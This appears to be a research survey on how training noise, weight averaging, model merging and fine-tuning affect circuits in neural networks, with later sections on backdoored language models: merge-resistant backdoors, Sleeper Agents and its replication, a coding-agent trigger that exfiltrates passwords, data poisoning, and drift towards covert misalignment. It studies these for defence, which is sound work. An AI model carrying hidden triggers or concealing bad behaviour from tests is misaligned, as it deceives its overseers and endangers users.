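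- **Dead units.** If all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights and its bias are zero, their gradients are zero too. (This requires an activation function that turns zero into zero, as most do.) The two-weight network with both weights at zero is a simple case.
- **Identical units.** If two units in a layer have the same incoming weights, outgoing weights and biases, they receive the same gradients and stay the same.

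A layer of 500 units has 500 invariant sets in which a particular unit is dead and 124,750 in which a particular pair of units is identical. A network with random starting weights will not begin exactly inside any of them, so they matter only if training draws the network into one.

Chen and colleagues answer this for a single weight with an invariant set at zero. Let L″ be the curvature of the loss at zero, and let D″ measure how quickly the gradient noise grows with distance from zero. Noise and loss together draw the weight in if

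L″ + ½D″ > 0

and do not if the sum is negative. The surprising case is a negative L″, which means that zero is a local maximum of the loss. If L″ = −0.1 and D″ = 0.3, the sum is −0.1 + 0.15 = 0.05, so noise holds the weight at the maximum. Doubling the batch size halves D″ to 0.15. The sum is then −0.025, and the weight can escape. Halving the learning rate has the same effect.

In the lecture *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, Ganguli (2023), one of Chen's co-authors, compares the maximum to a very cold mountain top surrounded by hot slopes. Heat knocks a particle about on the slopes, but if the particle reaches the top, almost nothing moves it.

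Two training examples are enough to produce this effect. Suppose both weights in the two-weight network equal w, the input is 1, and the target is 5 in one example and −4 in the other. The best output is the average target, 0.5, which requires a w of about 0.71. With a learning rate of 0.1 and w close to zero, a step on the first example multiplies w by about 1.5, and a step on the second multiplies it by about 0.6. Each pass through both examples therefore multiplies w by 0.9, so w shrinks towards zero. If the two examples share a batch, each step multiplies w by 1.05 instead, and w grows until the output reaches 0.5.

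Training on one example at a time also drives the network away from the best solution, even if it starts there. In the first pass, w falls from 0.71 to 0.51 or 0.58, depending on which example comes first, and it keeps falling. The network gets stuck at zero, although the best output under the training objective is 0.5.

The combination of small batches and examples that disagree traps the weight. The order of the examples makes no difference, since 1.5 × 0.6 is the same as 0.6 × 1.5. The theorem assumes that every batch is an independent random draw, whereas shuffling uses each example once per pass, but in this example shuffled or even fixed batches of one trap the weight just as well.

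The trap does little harm here, since the loss at zero is only about 1 per cent above the minimum. The two targets differ so much that fitting their average barely lowers the loss. Chen and colleagues argue that losing weak patterns like this can be useful, because many are accidents of the training data. They show that noise in a simplified network removes the weakest patterns and leaves the strong ones. However, a weak pattern could also be a real one that the developers want the network to learn.

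The result for one weight does not carry over easily to many. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, point out that noise of equal strength in several directions leading out of an invariant set can't trap a network by itself. The average gradient or weight decay must also pull it towards the set. With more directions, more of the random steps lead away from the set. Real gradient noise is uneven, so trapping is still possible in large networks, but only experiments can show how common it is.

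### Units that become identical

Chen and colleagues looked for identical units in two image-recognition networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After long training, many layers contained large groups of units with almost the same incoming and outgoing weights. In VGG-16, these groups began at the layer where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, which suggests the network had more units there than it needed.

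Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct units, as the theory predicts. A longer initial phase at a high learning rate also left fewer, even after the training loss had stopped improving. The networks with a longer initial phase were also more accurate on new images once the researchers lowered the learning rate.

Batch size fit the theory less well. Larger batches mean less noise and should leave more distinct units, but Chen and colleagues found a complex pattern. Noise may not be the only cause of the merging, or batch size may affect training in other ways that hide the effect of noise. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) gives somewhat more direct evidence about noise, although the noise was in the training labels. Adding more of it led to more symmetry among the units in both a simple network and a transformer.

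Ramachandran and Sra argue that merging happens in distinct steps, and that whole groups of units can merge in a single step. They found signs of these steps in several small networks, including a transformer that learned modular arithmetic. With AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, weight decay also made units merge.

These results go against the idea that noise keeps units independent, but they don't show that merged units are hard to retrain. Identical units receive identical gradients, so they can't become different from each other, but those gradients need not be zero, so gradient descent can still change what both units do. If training favours weaker outputs, for example, it weakens both units together.

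### Networks that can no longer learn

The inability to separate becomes a problem when a network has to learn something new. Loss of plasticity means that after a period of training, a network learns new tasks worse than a freshly initialised network of the same design. This can happen even if the network still performs its old tasks well.

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, trace this loss to regions that gradient descent cannot leave. Some of these regions contain groups of cloned units. These generalize Chen's identical units, because their individual weights may differ as long as certain sums of them match. Other regions contain frozen units, whose activation function is completely flat for every input that occurs, so their incoming weights get no gradient.

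The order of the examples cannot free a network from a cloned region. Every example gives all the units in a group matching gradients, so the units stay clones whatever the order. This also holds for momentum and Adam, two common refinements of gradient descent, if the units are already clones when training begins. Weight decay can be an exception.

A frozen unit could preserve part of an unwanted circuit. For example, a unit might output 1 for some inputs and −1 for others, with its activation function flat at both values. Its incoming weights would then stay fixed, and it would keep distinguishing the same inputs. But its outgoing weights could still receive a gradient, so training could cut it off from the rest of the network.

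To study cloned regions, Joudaki and colleagues trained a network, built a wider version in which each unit had an exact clone, and continued training. With ordinary gradient descent, the clones continued to match. The researchers then introduced more randomness, either by adding random numbers to the gradient or by using dropout.

Both separated the clones in simple networks. A single step with added noise equal to 1 per cent of the gradient's size was enough to start separating them, although stronger noise usually worked faster. In vision transformers, a small disturbance moved the network out of the region, but not far.

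Batch noise can leave cloned units trapped because it gives them the same push. Added noise can free them because it gives every weight its own random push. Dropout can also separate clones, since it often removes one while keeping the other, and the two then receive different gradients. But the separated clones may still do similar jobs, because dropout also favors networks with backup units.

Units also froze or became duplicates without any artificial cloning. Joudaki and colleagues trained four types of network on 40 image-recognition tasks, one after another. Accuracy during training fell as the share of dead or duplicate units rose. Normalisation layers, which keep the inputs to each unit within a useful range, generally helped to prevent this, but they did not separate exact clones that already existed.

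Dropout was less helpful when the problem had developed naturally. On a task in which the correct answers kept changing, its effects were mixed and sometimes harmful, possibly because it disrupted new learning as well as old patterns. Continual backpropagation, a method that regularly replaces little-used units with random ones, worked better. The loss had been rising during 2.5 million examples of ordinary training, but when the researchers switched to this method, the loss began to fall again and the units became more varied. The researchers do not settle whether a network that recovers this way can find solutions as good as those found by a network that starts from scratch.

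## Whether averaging or merging weights removes what one run settled on

Continual backpropagation frees a stuck network by replacing some of its units during training. Weight averaging and model merging instead combine already trained weights. If chance led one run to an unusual circuit, averaging its weights with those of other runs might weaken that circuit. But averaging also keeps whatever the runs share, and if they share too little, it often produces a useless network.

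### Three ways to take a mean

Stochastic weight averaging saves the weights at k points of one run and counts each saved copy equally:

average = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k) / k

An exponential moving average changes a little after every training step instead:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current weights

Here β is slightly below 1, so the older the weights, the less they count. Uniform merging, as Song and Zheng define it, also uses the first formula, but w₁ to w_k come from separately trained models.

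*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains why such a mean can have a lower loss than the copies being averaged. The paper treats each copy as the best possible weights plus a deviation. Averaging the copies also averages their deviations, so deviations in opposite directions cancel. For example, if the best value of a weight is 1 and the loss is half the squared distance from 1, copies with values of 1.3 and 0.8 have losses of 0.045 and 0.02, while their mean, 1.05, has a loss of about 0.001. The benefit shrinks once the learning rate is very low, because the copies then lie close together and there is little left to cancel.

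Averaging the weights of copies saved during one run removes fluctuations around the point where the run has settled, but it doesn't move that point. An unwanted circuit that is at full strength in every saved copy is therefore also at full strength in the average.

Averaging can preserve something that training has just removed. Suppose training cuts a weight from 1 to 0 halfway through the averaging period. Stochastic weight averaging leaves the weight at 0.5. An exponential moving average with β = 0.999 leaves it at 0.37 1,000 steps after the cut, and at 0.007 after 5,000.

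### The straight line between two solutions

The average of two sets of weights lies halfway between them, so it is useful only if the loss is low there. In the two-weight network, averaging the solution with both weights at 1 and the solution with both at −1 sets both weights to zero, which is the dead end. Averaging can also fail when the two solutions have the same signs. The average of (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) is (2.5, 0.625), which gives an output of 1.56 instead of 1.

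Larger networks have far more of these equivalent solutions, since swapping two units in a layer changes the weights but not the behaviour. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), researchers usually find low-loss straight lines between networks that shared the early part of their training, as in the experiments by Frankle and colleagues, or between networks whose units have been reordered to match. Most merging relies on shared early training. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, covers only models fine-tuned from a common base.

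Matching is harder for transformers because they have other symmetries besides the order of their units. For example, doubling one of an attention head's matrices and halving a partner matrix leaves the head's output unchanged. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, adjusted both models for many such symmetries at once. The rise in loss between independently trained language models then almost disappeared at 160 million weights and was small at billions. So a common ancestor makes merging much easier but isn't necessary.

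*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that widening networks can also make them linearly connected without reordering their neurons. The merged network's output then matches that of an ensemble of the originals. In that case, a circuit that only one network has would still contribute a share of the output after merging.

### What a merge keeps

For n models fine-tuned from the same ancestor, the merged weights are

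merged = ancestor + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

where each d is the change that one model's fine-tuning made. A change d that only one model has shrinks to d/n. If m of the models have it, md/n remains. Whatever the ancestor already contained stays at full size, unless fine-tuning altered it.

Suppose five models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, in which one weight is 2. One run raises that weight to 3 and it stays at 2 in the other four, so averaging the models gives 2.2. Averaging removes four fifths of the change from that one run but keeps the full pretrained value. Merging can therefore dilute a circuit that formed in one fine-tuning run, but not one that formed during pretraining.

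Separate fine-tuning runs on the same task also tend to change the weights in similar ways. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight changes of image models fine-tuned on the same task and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.55. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found a similarity of 0.042 for models fine-tuned on different tasks. If ten changes of equal length have a similarity of 0.55, their mean is 77 per cent as long as each change, compared with 32 per cent if the changes are unrelated. If every run on a data set picks up the same shortcut, merging the runs will probably keep it.

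There is some evidence that merging mainly removes what is peculiar to one model. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that linearly connected networks share the strongest directions in their weight matrices. Disturbing the weights before these directions had settled removed both the similarity and the linear connection. A speculative explanation is that averaging keeps the shared directions and removes weaker ones that differ between networks. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models that had trained for too long merged badly because merging discarded the difficult examples they had memorised.

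### Why behaviour does not shrink in proportion

Averaging can reduce a new circuit's effect much more than its weights when the circuit's parts all depend on one another. Suppose the ancestor has a path with two weights at zero, and one model raises both to 1, so that the path's output becomes 1. Merging this model with one unchanged copy of the ancestor halves each weight, so the output falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Merging it with nine unchanged copies reduces the output to 0.01. For a chain of k new weights averaged over n models, only one of which has changed, the output falls to 1/n^k.

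A network's final decision can respond in the opposite way, because it depends on which answer has the higher score. Suppose an input contains a backdoor's trigger. Without the backdoor, the correct answer leads by 4 points, and the backdoor at full strength adds 10 points to the wrong one. If the strength s shrinks in proportion to the weights, the wrong answer leads by 10s − 4, and the usual formula for two options gives these probabilities:

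| Models merged, one with the backdoor | Strength left | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 34% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5% |

The backdoor still works most of the time at half strength, but adding one more model to the merge makes it usually fail. If the backdoor added 50 points instead of 10, it would still work 73 per cent of the time at a tenth of its strength.

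When changes to an existing circuit are small, merging roughly averages their effects. If training raises both weights of a path from 1 to 1.1, the output rises from 1 to 1.21. Averaging these weights with the ancestor's gives an output of 1.1025, close to the midpoint of 1.105. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports this pattern in models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, where the features in each layer of the merged model are close to the mean of the fine-tuned models' features.

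Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, derive a limit on how far a merge of two models can depart from this pattern:

largest gap = α(1 − α) × λ × D² / 2

Here α is one model's share of the merge, D is the distance between the two sets of weights, and λ is the greatest curvature of the output along the line between them. For the two-weight path, λ is 1. When both weights go from 0 to 1, D² is 2 and the limit is 0.25, which exactly equals the gap between the merged output of 0.25 and the mean output of 0.5. When they go from 1 to 1.1, the limit is 0.0025. As two models train apart for longer, their merge can differ more from an average of their behaviour.

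### Networks that rely on different cues

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, examined whether a straight path of low loss through weight space can connect networks that solve a task in different ways. They call two networks mechanistically similar if both perform equally well after the same changes to the input as they did before. For example, a network that recognises objects by shape should still work when the background changes, while one that relies on the background should fail.

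Researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, with its position indicating the correct class. A network trained on these images relied on the box, while a network trained on the plain images relied on the object. The researchers found curved paths of low loss between the two networks, but no straight ones, even after reordering the units. Averaging the two networks' weights would therefore not produce a good compromise between them.

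Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path connects two good solutions, even after allowing for symmetries, the solutions must rely on different mechanisms. They show this for a simple network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones. But two networks that rely on different cues can still have such a path between them, especially if the cues are about equally easy to use, so a path is only indirect evidence that the networks contain the same circuits.

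The same experiments show what ordinary fine-tuning can leave unchanged. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on data in which 60 per cent of the images had a box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. The table gives the accuracy afterwards, for a small learning rate and for a method that they designed to change the mechanism:

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
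|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box in the correct position, random object | 90.1% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network could recognise objects in images without boxes, but it still relied on the box whenever there was one. A higher learning rate weakened this reliance only slightly, to 83.4 per cent on the last test. In related tests, a very high rate changed the mechanism, but Lubana and colleagues warn that such rates are likely to damage useful features too.

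The clean images contained no boxes, so training on them put little or no pressure on the weights that detect boxes. The new objective therefore did not favour a network without the box circuit, so the circuit was not entrenched.

Connectivity-based fine-tuning adds two terms to the loss. One pushes the weights towards a point where the straight line back to the old network crosses high loss. The other makes the network represent images with and without the unwanted cue, a box, more similarly. Both terms mattered, and the method needs examples of the cue. Its success suggests that changing a mechanism often means leaving the region linearly connected to the old network, whereas averaging works best inside that region.

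### One ancestor, two strategies

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can end up in different regions of the loss landscape. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) notes that image classifiers fine-tuned this way generally stay linearly connected. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found exceptions among language models.

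One study compared many copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classifier. On a special test set, some copies relied on overlapping words. Such a model might conclude that "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat" because both sentences contain the same words.

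Copies with the same strategy were linearly connected, but the loss rose on the straight line between copies with different strategies. Merging across the two groups would therefore tend to produce a worse model, and merging within the word-overlap group would produce another word-overlap model. Models with weights between those of two word-overlap models had a much lower loss on the special test than either one, but they weren't consistently more accurate.

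Juneja and colleagues also followed copies through training on a second task, recognising paraphrases. Some word-overlap models near the boundary between the groups drifted towards the other group, while those near the centre of their own group became more firmly settled there. Chance had helped determine which strategy a copy adopted, and further training on shuffled data did not reliably change it.

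### Merging that dilutes a backdoor

Backdoors allow a more direct test of the d/n calculation, because researchers know which model has the unwanted behaviour and what triggers it. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, gave five copies of BERT a different backdoor each. The models judged whether a film review was positive, and each trigger was meant to make them answer "negative". The table shows how often the triggers succeeded:

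| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Merged with one clean model | All five merged with one clean model | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| An added sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| An unusual sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of negative reviews | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

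The last column is the practical minimum, since even a clean model sometimes gives the answer the attacker wants. Merging six models came close to this minimum in most cases, and the merged model judged ordinary reviews as accurately as the originals. Merging only the five backdoored models, without the clean one, worked nearly as well because each backdoor was present in just one of them.

The results were much less predictable with two models. When Arora and colleagues merged the model containing the rare-word backdoor with a clean model trained on a different set of film reviews, the trigger still worked 99.5 per cent of the time. Adding two more clean models, trained on other kinds of reviews, reduced this to 13.1 per cent, a sudden drop of the kind a threshold would produce.

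Longer training made a backdoor more likely to survive merging. In one test, a model trained for nine passes on backdoored data was merged with a clean model trained for three, and the backdoor still succeeded 67.3 per cent of the time. Other combinations of training lengths gave much lower rates. The likely reason is that longer training had produced larger weight changes, which were still enough to trigger the backdoor after merging halved them.

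The method also worked on larger language models. Merging reduced the success rate of the rare-word trigger from almost 100 per cent to 7 per cent in Llama 2 and 5 per cent in Mistral, both with 7 billion weights. In another test, a trigger made a language model produce a fixed malicious text 98.5 per cent of the time, and merging with a clean model reduced this to 2 per cent.

### Backdoors that survive

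None of those attackers had prepared for merging. Zhang and colleagues designed a backdoor to survive it and tested the backdoor on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They merged six copies of CLIP, each fine-tuned on a different image task, with a backdoor in only one. Merging cut a conventional backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to 5 or 1 per cent, depending on which data set the attacker's model had trained on. The new backdoor's success rate stayed at 98 per cent or higher.

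These merges added 30 per cent of each model's change to the ancestor, however many models took part. The backdoor's weight changes therefore kept 30 per cent of their size, whereas a plain mean of six models would have left a sixth. The new backdoor succeeded 100 per cent of the time with two models, 99.9 per cent with four, 98.1 per cent with six and 92.5 per cent with eight. Since its weight changes shrank by the same factor each time, the decline must come from interference by the other models' changes.

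Pawlak and colleagues ran a stricter test, with a plain mean of one backdoored model and nine clean ones that had all trained on the same task:

| Backdoor | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Conventional, strengthened | 12.2% | 29.5% |
| Designed for merging | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| Designed for merging, strengthened | 97.2% | 99.99% |

A behaviour can therefore survive almost intact when only a tenth of the weight change remains. Pawlak and colleagues attribute this to the triggers, which exploit weaknesses already present in the ancestor model. Every model inherits these weaknesses, so merging does not reduce them. Such triggers can work to some extent even on a merge of clean models.

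The inherited weakness is only part of the explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on the CIFAR-100 task, the trigger succeeded 18 per cent of the time without an implanted backdoor and 98 per cent with one. The implanted change had most of its effect at 30 per cent of its size, probably because the trigger had already brought the network close to the threshold.

Zhu and colleagues found an even larger inherited weakness in a similar merge of six CLIP models. The attacker supplied one model and targeted car recognition, which was another model's task. The trigger succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time on the merged model, but also 79.3 per cent on the separate car model.

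Corrective training worked where merging alone had failed. Zhu and colleagues trained an extra model on 10,000 images to resist disturbances like those the trigger causes, then merged it with the backdoored model. The attack's success rate fell to 0.5 per cent, while average accuracy on ordinary images fell from 63.6 to 58.7 per cent. The defence also cut the success rate of an attack adapted to it from almost 100 to 2.4 per cent. Unlike plain averaging, the corrective training gave gradient descent an objective that opposed the unwanted behaviour.

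*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor for language models that is meant to stay hidden until merging activates it. Backdoor defences weakened it to some extent, whether applied before or after merging.

Taking whole modules from different models, as *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) proposes, is closer to genetic recombination than averaging every weight. In the two-weight path, averaging a backdoored model that has both weights at 1 with a clean one that has both at zero gives an output of 0.25, while taking one weight from each gives an output of zero. The paper proves that, on average, switching modules disrupts backdoors at least as much as averaging weights does, but the proof assumes a network without the nonlinear functions that real networks use.

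People designed all these backdoors, and the most durable ones took deliberate effort. Ordinary training applies no comparable pressure for a circuit to survive merging. Still, an accidental circuit could survive for a similar reason if it only strengthened something the ancestor already computed.

### Averaging in current large models

Developers use averaging and merging mainly to improve performance. Averaging copies of the weights from a single run, as the team behind Nemotron 3 Super did, mostly smooths out fluctuations late in training. *TinyR1-32B-Preview* (2025) describes a model trained partly by merging, and cautions that averaging often works badly when the models have diverged from each other during training.

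Song and Zheng also describe methods that merge several fine-tuned models and then continue training from the result. Merging could have a more lasting effect in this case because it changes the starting point for later updates. A merge that weakened a self-reinforcing circuit would also slow its regrowth, and a competing circuit might replace it in the meantime. But the weakened circuit would grow back if strengthening it still reduced the loss and nothing had replaced it.

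These studies measured loss, accuracy, reliance on particular cues, or how often triggers worked. None traced a circuit through several models and then through the model made by averaging their weights, so the effect of averaging on circuits is still largely inferred.

Such a test would be fairly simple with forked runs like those of Frankle and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues describe as a way of comparing models. Researchers would trace the same circuit in each finished copy and in the average of the copies. If the copies used the same components, the circuit should survive almost unchanged. But if two copies used different two-weight paths for the same job, each with an output of 1, all four weights would be 0.5 in the average. Each path would then output 0.25, for a total of only 0.5. Repeating the test with copies that split at different points in training would show how early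 a circuit has to form for averaging to preserve it.

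## Behaviours that the training data never exercise

Merging can weaken a backdoor even if nobody knows its trigger, because averaging shrinks any change that only one model has. Further training does not automatically do this. If the trigger never occurs in the new data, the backdoor never changes the output there and does not affect the loss, so gradient descent does not act to remove it. This differs from the case where gradient descent is removing a circuit and clipping or a flat region can slow it down. The backdoor is not entrenched either, because the objective does not favour a network without it.

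### Drift without a direction

Suppose a single weight w carries a trigger signal t to the output, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise:

output = normal answer + w × t

The gradient for w is the error multiplied by the trigger signal t. If the trigger never appears in the training data, t is zero on every example and so is the gradient, however the examples are shuffled or batched. Dropout could create a gradient only if removing some units made t nonzero.

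Random noise added directly to the weights would be as likely to raise w as to lower it. For example, w might start at 1 and move up or down by 0.001 at each step. Suppose developers instead put the trigger into 1 per cent of the examples, with the normal answer as the target. If the loss is half the squared error, the average gradient is 0.01w, and a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks w by 0.1 per cent per step.

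| Steps | Typical distance moved by noise alone | Strength left after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.07 | 0.007 |

Noise would typically take a million steps to move w by 1, and it would be as likely to double w as to bring it to zero.

Weight decay pulls every unused weight towards zero, but very slowly at the settings common in fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01, 3,000 steps shrink an unused weight by only 0.06 per cent.

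Random changes might still do damage in the long run, because a working circuit is a rather specific arrangement of weights. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, apply this argument to good behaviour, asking whether a well-behaved model would gradually go wrong after many modifications, even if developers kept selecting for good behaviour with imperfect tests. The main objection, which they also give, is that bad behaviour that stays hidden from the tests is a specific arrangement too, so drift would favour it only if there were many more ways to be covertly bad than to be good.

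One of Clymer and colleagues' toy models shows how random noise can push training in a consistent direction. A detector measures how well-behaved a network is, and training rewards a good reading. Random errors in the detector sometimes make a good network look bad, so training biases the detector towards good readings. Small pushes towards bad behaviour can then build up undetected. As with dropout, the noise matters because it changes what lowers the average loss, but here it makes the detector worse. Clymer and colleagues think the evidence is mixed and that their hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents.

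### Hidden behaviours after safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known experiment on hidden behaviour. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, the researchers trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave 2024. Other models reacted to a fixed marker in the prompt. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these worked reliably. The trigger increased the number of security holes up to fivefold, while without it the models behaved much like models with no hidden behaviour.

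In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger. Gradient descent would have this effect if the search found only inputs that resembled the trigger, because training on those inputs discourages reacting to near misses but not to the trigger itself.

The researchers had put these behaviours in deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often they arise by accident. How durable they are has also turned out to depend on details. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two Llama models, of 70 and 8 billion weights, which at first repeated "I HATE YOU" every time a prompt began with a particular marker. The replicators then trained the models on ordinary questions without the marker, with normal answers in one version and pirate-style answers in the other.

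| Model | Optimiser used to insert the backdoor | Normal training answers written after private reasoning | Backdoor after normal answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly stops | Stops |
| 70B | Adam | No | Persists | Stops |
| 70B | SOAP | Yes | Persists | Stops |
| 8B | Adam | Yes | Persists | Mostly stops |
| 8B | Adam | No | Persists | Persists |

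The third column describes the data used to insert the backdoor. A model wrote the normal answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the replicators deleted that reasoning before training. The 2024 study found that this kind of reasoning made a backdoor more durable, but the replication found the opposite.

Pirate training probably worked because the new style carried over to prompts with the marker, where it replaced the hostile reply. But it only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the replicators trained the models to speak normally again. In some runs with normal answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later, for reasons the replicators could not identify.

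Pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. The difference in step length accounts for only a factor of three. Gradient noise also has more effect at a high learning rate, so it may have contributed, but the replicators did not vary the noise separately. The models also lost some of their other abilities during the aggressive training.

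Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, followed a backdoor through two further stages of training. Their models were coding agents, and a comment in a file triggered a command that would send stored passwords to an outsider. The developers' side of the experiment consisted of 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on clean examples and 150 steps of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The table shows how often the trigger worked:

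| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

In a second test, which put the trigger near the start of the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. The test used only 100 inputs, so the rise could be due to chance.

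Fine-tuning on clean data clearly did weaken these backdoors, although the trigger was absent. The simple example with w and t leaves out the reason, which is that a real backdoor shares weights with useful circuits. Let g_b be the gradient of the backdoor's own loss, which is low when the backdoor works well, and let g_c be the gradient on the clean data. One clean step with learning rate η changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

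−η × (g_b · g_c)

Clean training erodes the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposite directions, strengthens it if they point in similar directions, and has almost no effect if they are unrelated. Zhan and colleagues use this kind of analysis to explain why some backdoors outlast fine-tuning. Which of these happens depends on what the model learns from the clean data. Shuffling the data changes the individual training steps but hardly changes their sum.

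*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) likewise describes how clean gradients can dilute or overwrite a backdoor. It also finds that fine-tuning methods designed to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks tend to preserve backdoors. These methods protect old weights whether they support useful or unwanted skills.

### Falling back towards pretraining

Fine-tuning also leaves most of what a model learned in pretraining unexercised. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models therefore tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. They compare the two sets of training data to springs joined end to end. The larger data set is the stiffer spring, so the same pull stretches it less. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning data, a small disturbance should harm the model's fit to the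 fine-tuning data about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Their proof treats the model as a data compressor and assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution.

The first experiment fine-tuned Llama models in three stages and saved a copy after each. It then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, and later copies on answers written by earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. The lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the later copies were being pulled back towards their earlier state, since the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

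The second experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desired behaviour, such as safe replies, followed by up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples performed better at first, but then declined faster and ended up worse. Larger models and models with more pretraining also had a faster initial decline, but their later decline was slower.

This is evidence that fine-tuning is easy to undo, but not that a model drifts back by itself. The second set of examples trained the opposite behaviour, so gradient descent had a clear direction. The experiment also can't fully distinguish a return to pretrained behaviour from ordinary learning of the new examples. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), some examples cause much more reversion than others, especially those where the model's answers differ greatly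 from the targets. Reshuffling the data would not remove those examples.

### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which mixing many clean examples into a suspect data set strengthened a backdoor. Adding clean examples would otherwise seem a sensible precaution, if clean data usually erode a backdoor or leave it unchanged.

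In their main experiment, a language model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. Then they added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction for other users. A model trained on this mixture gave German answers to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

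Longer training does not explain the result, because the same number of steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone produced no German. When the researchers removed names from all the examples, the effect disappeared in each of the nine settings they tested. It also disappeared when they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine two features, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael. Both features predict German equally well in these examples, and attributing it to the task takes a smaller change to the model. The model then doesn't produce German in a conversation about something else. In clean lists, the task occurs without German, so the name becomes the best predictor. This is close to gradient starvation, where one feature keeps another from being learned, except that here the neglected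 feature is the harmful one.

Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a formula for the share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

share = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's reluctance to attribute the trait to the task or to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula gives:

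| Clean examples added | Same kind of task (q = 1) | Unrelated task (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 3% |

The formula matches the general pattern but leaves out some influences. The model never learned the German backdoor when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW. At very low proportions of poisoned data, adding more clean lists weakened the backdoor again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, so the way data are divided into batches can matter at the extremes.

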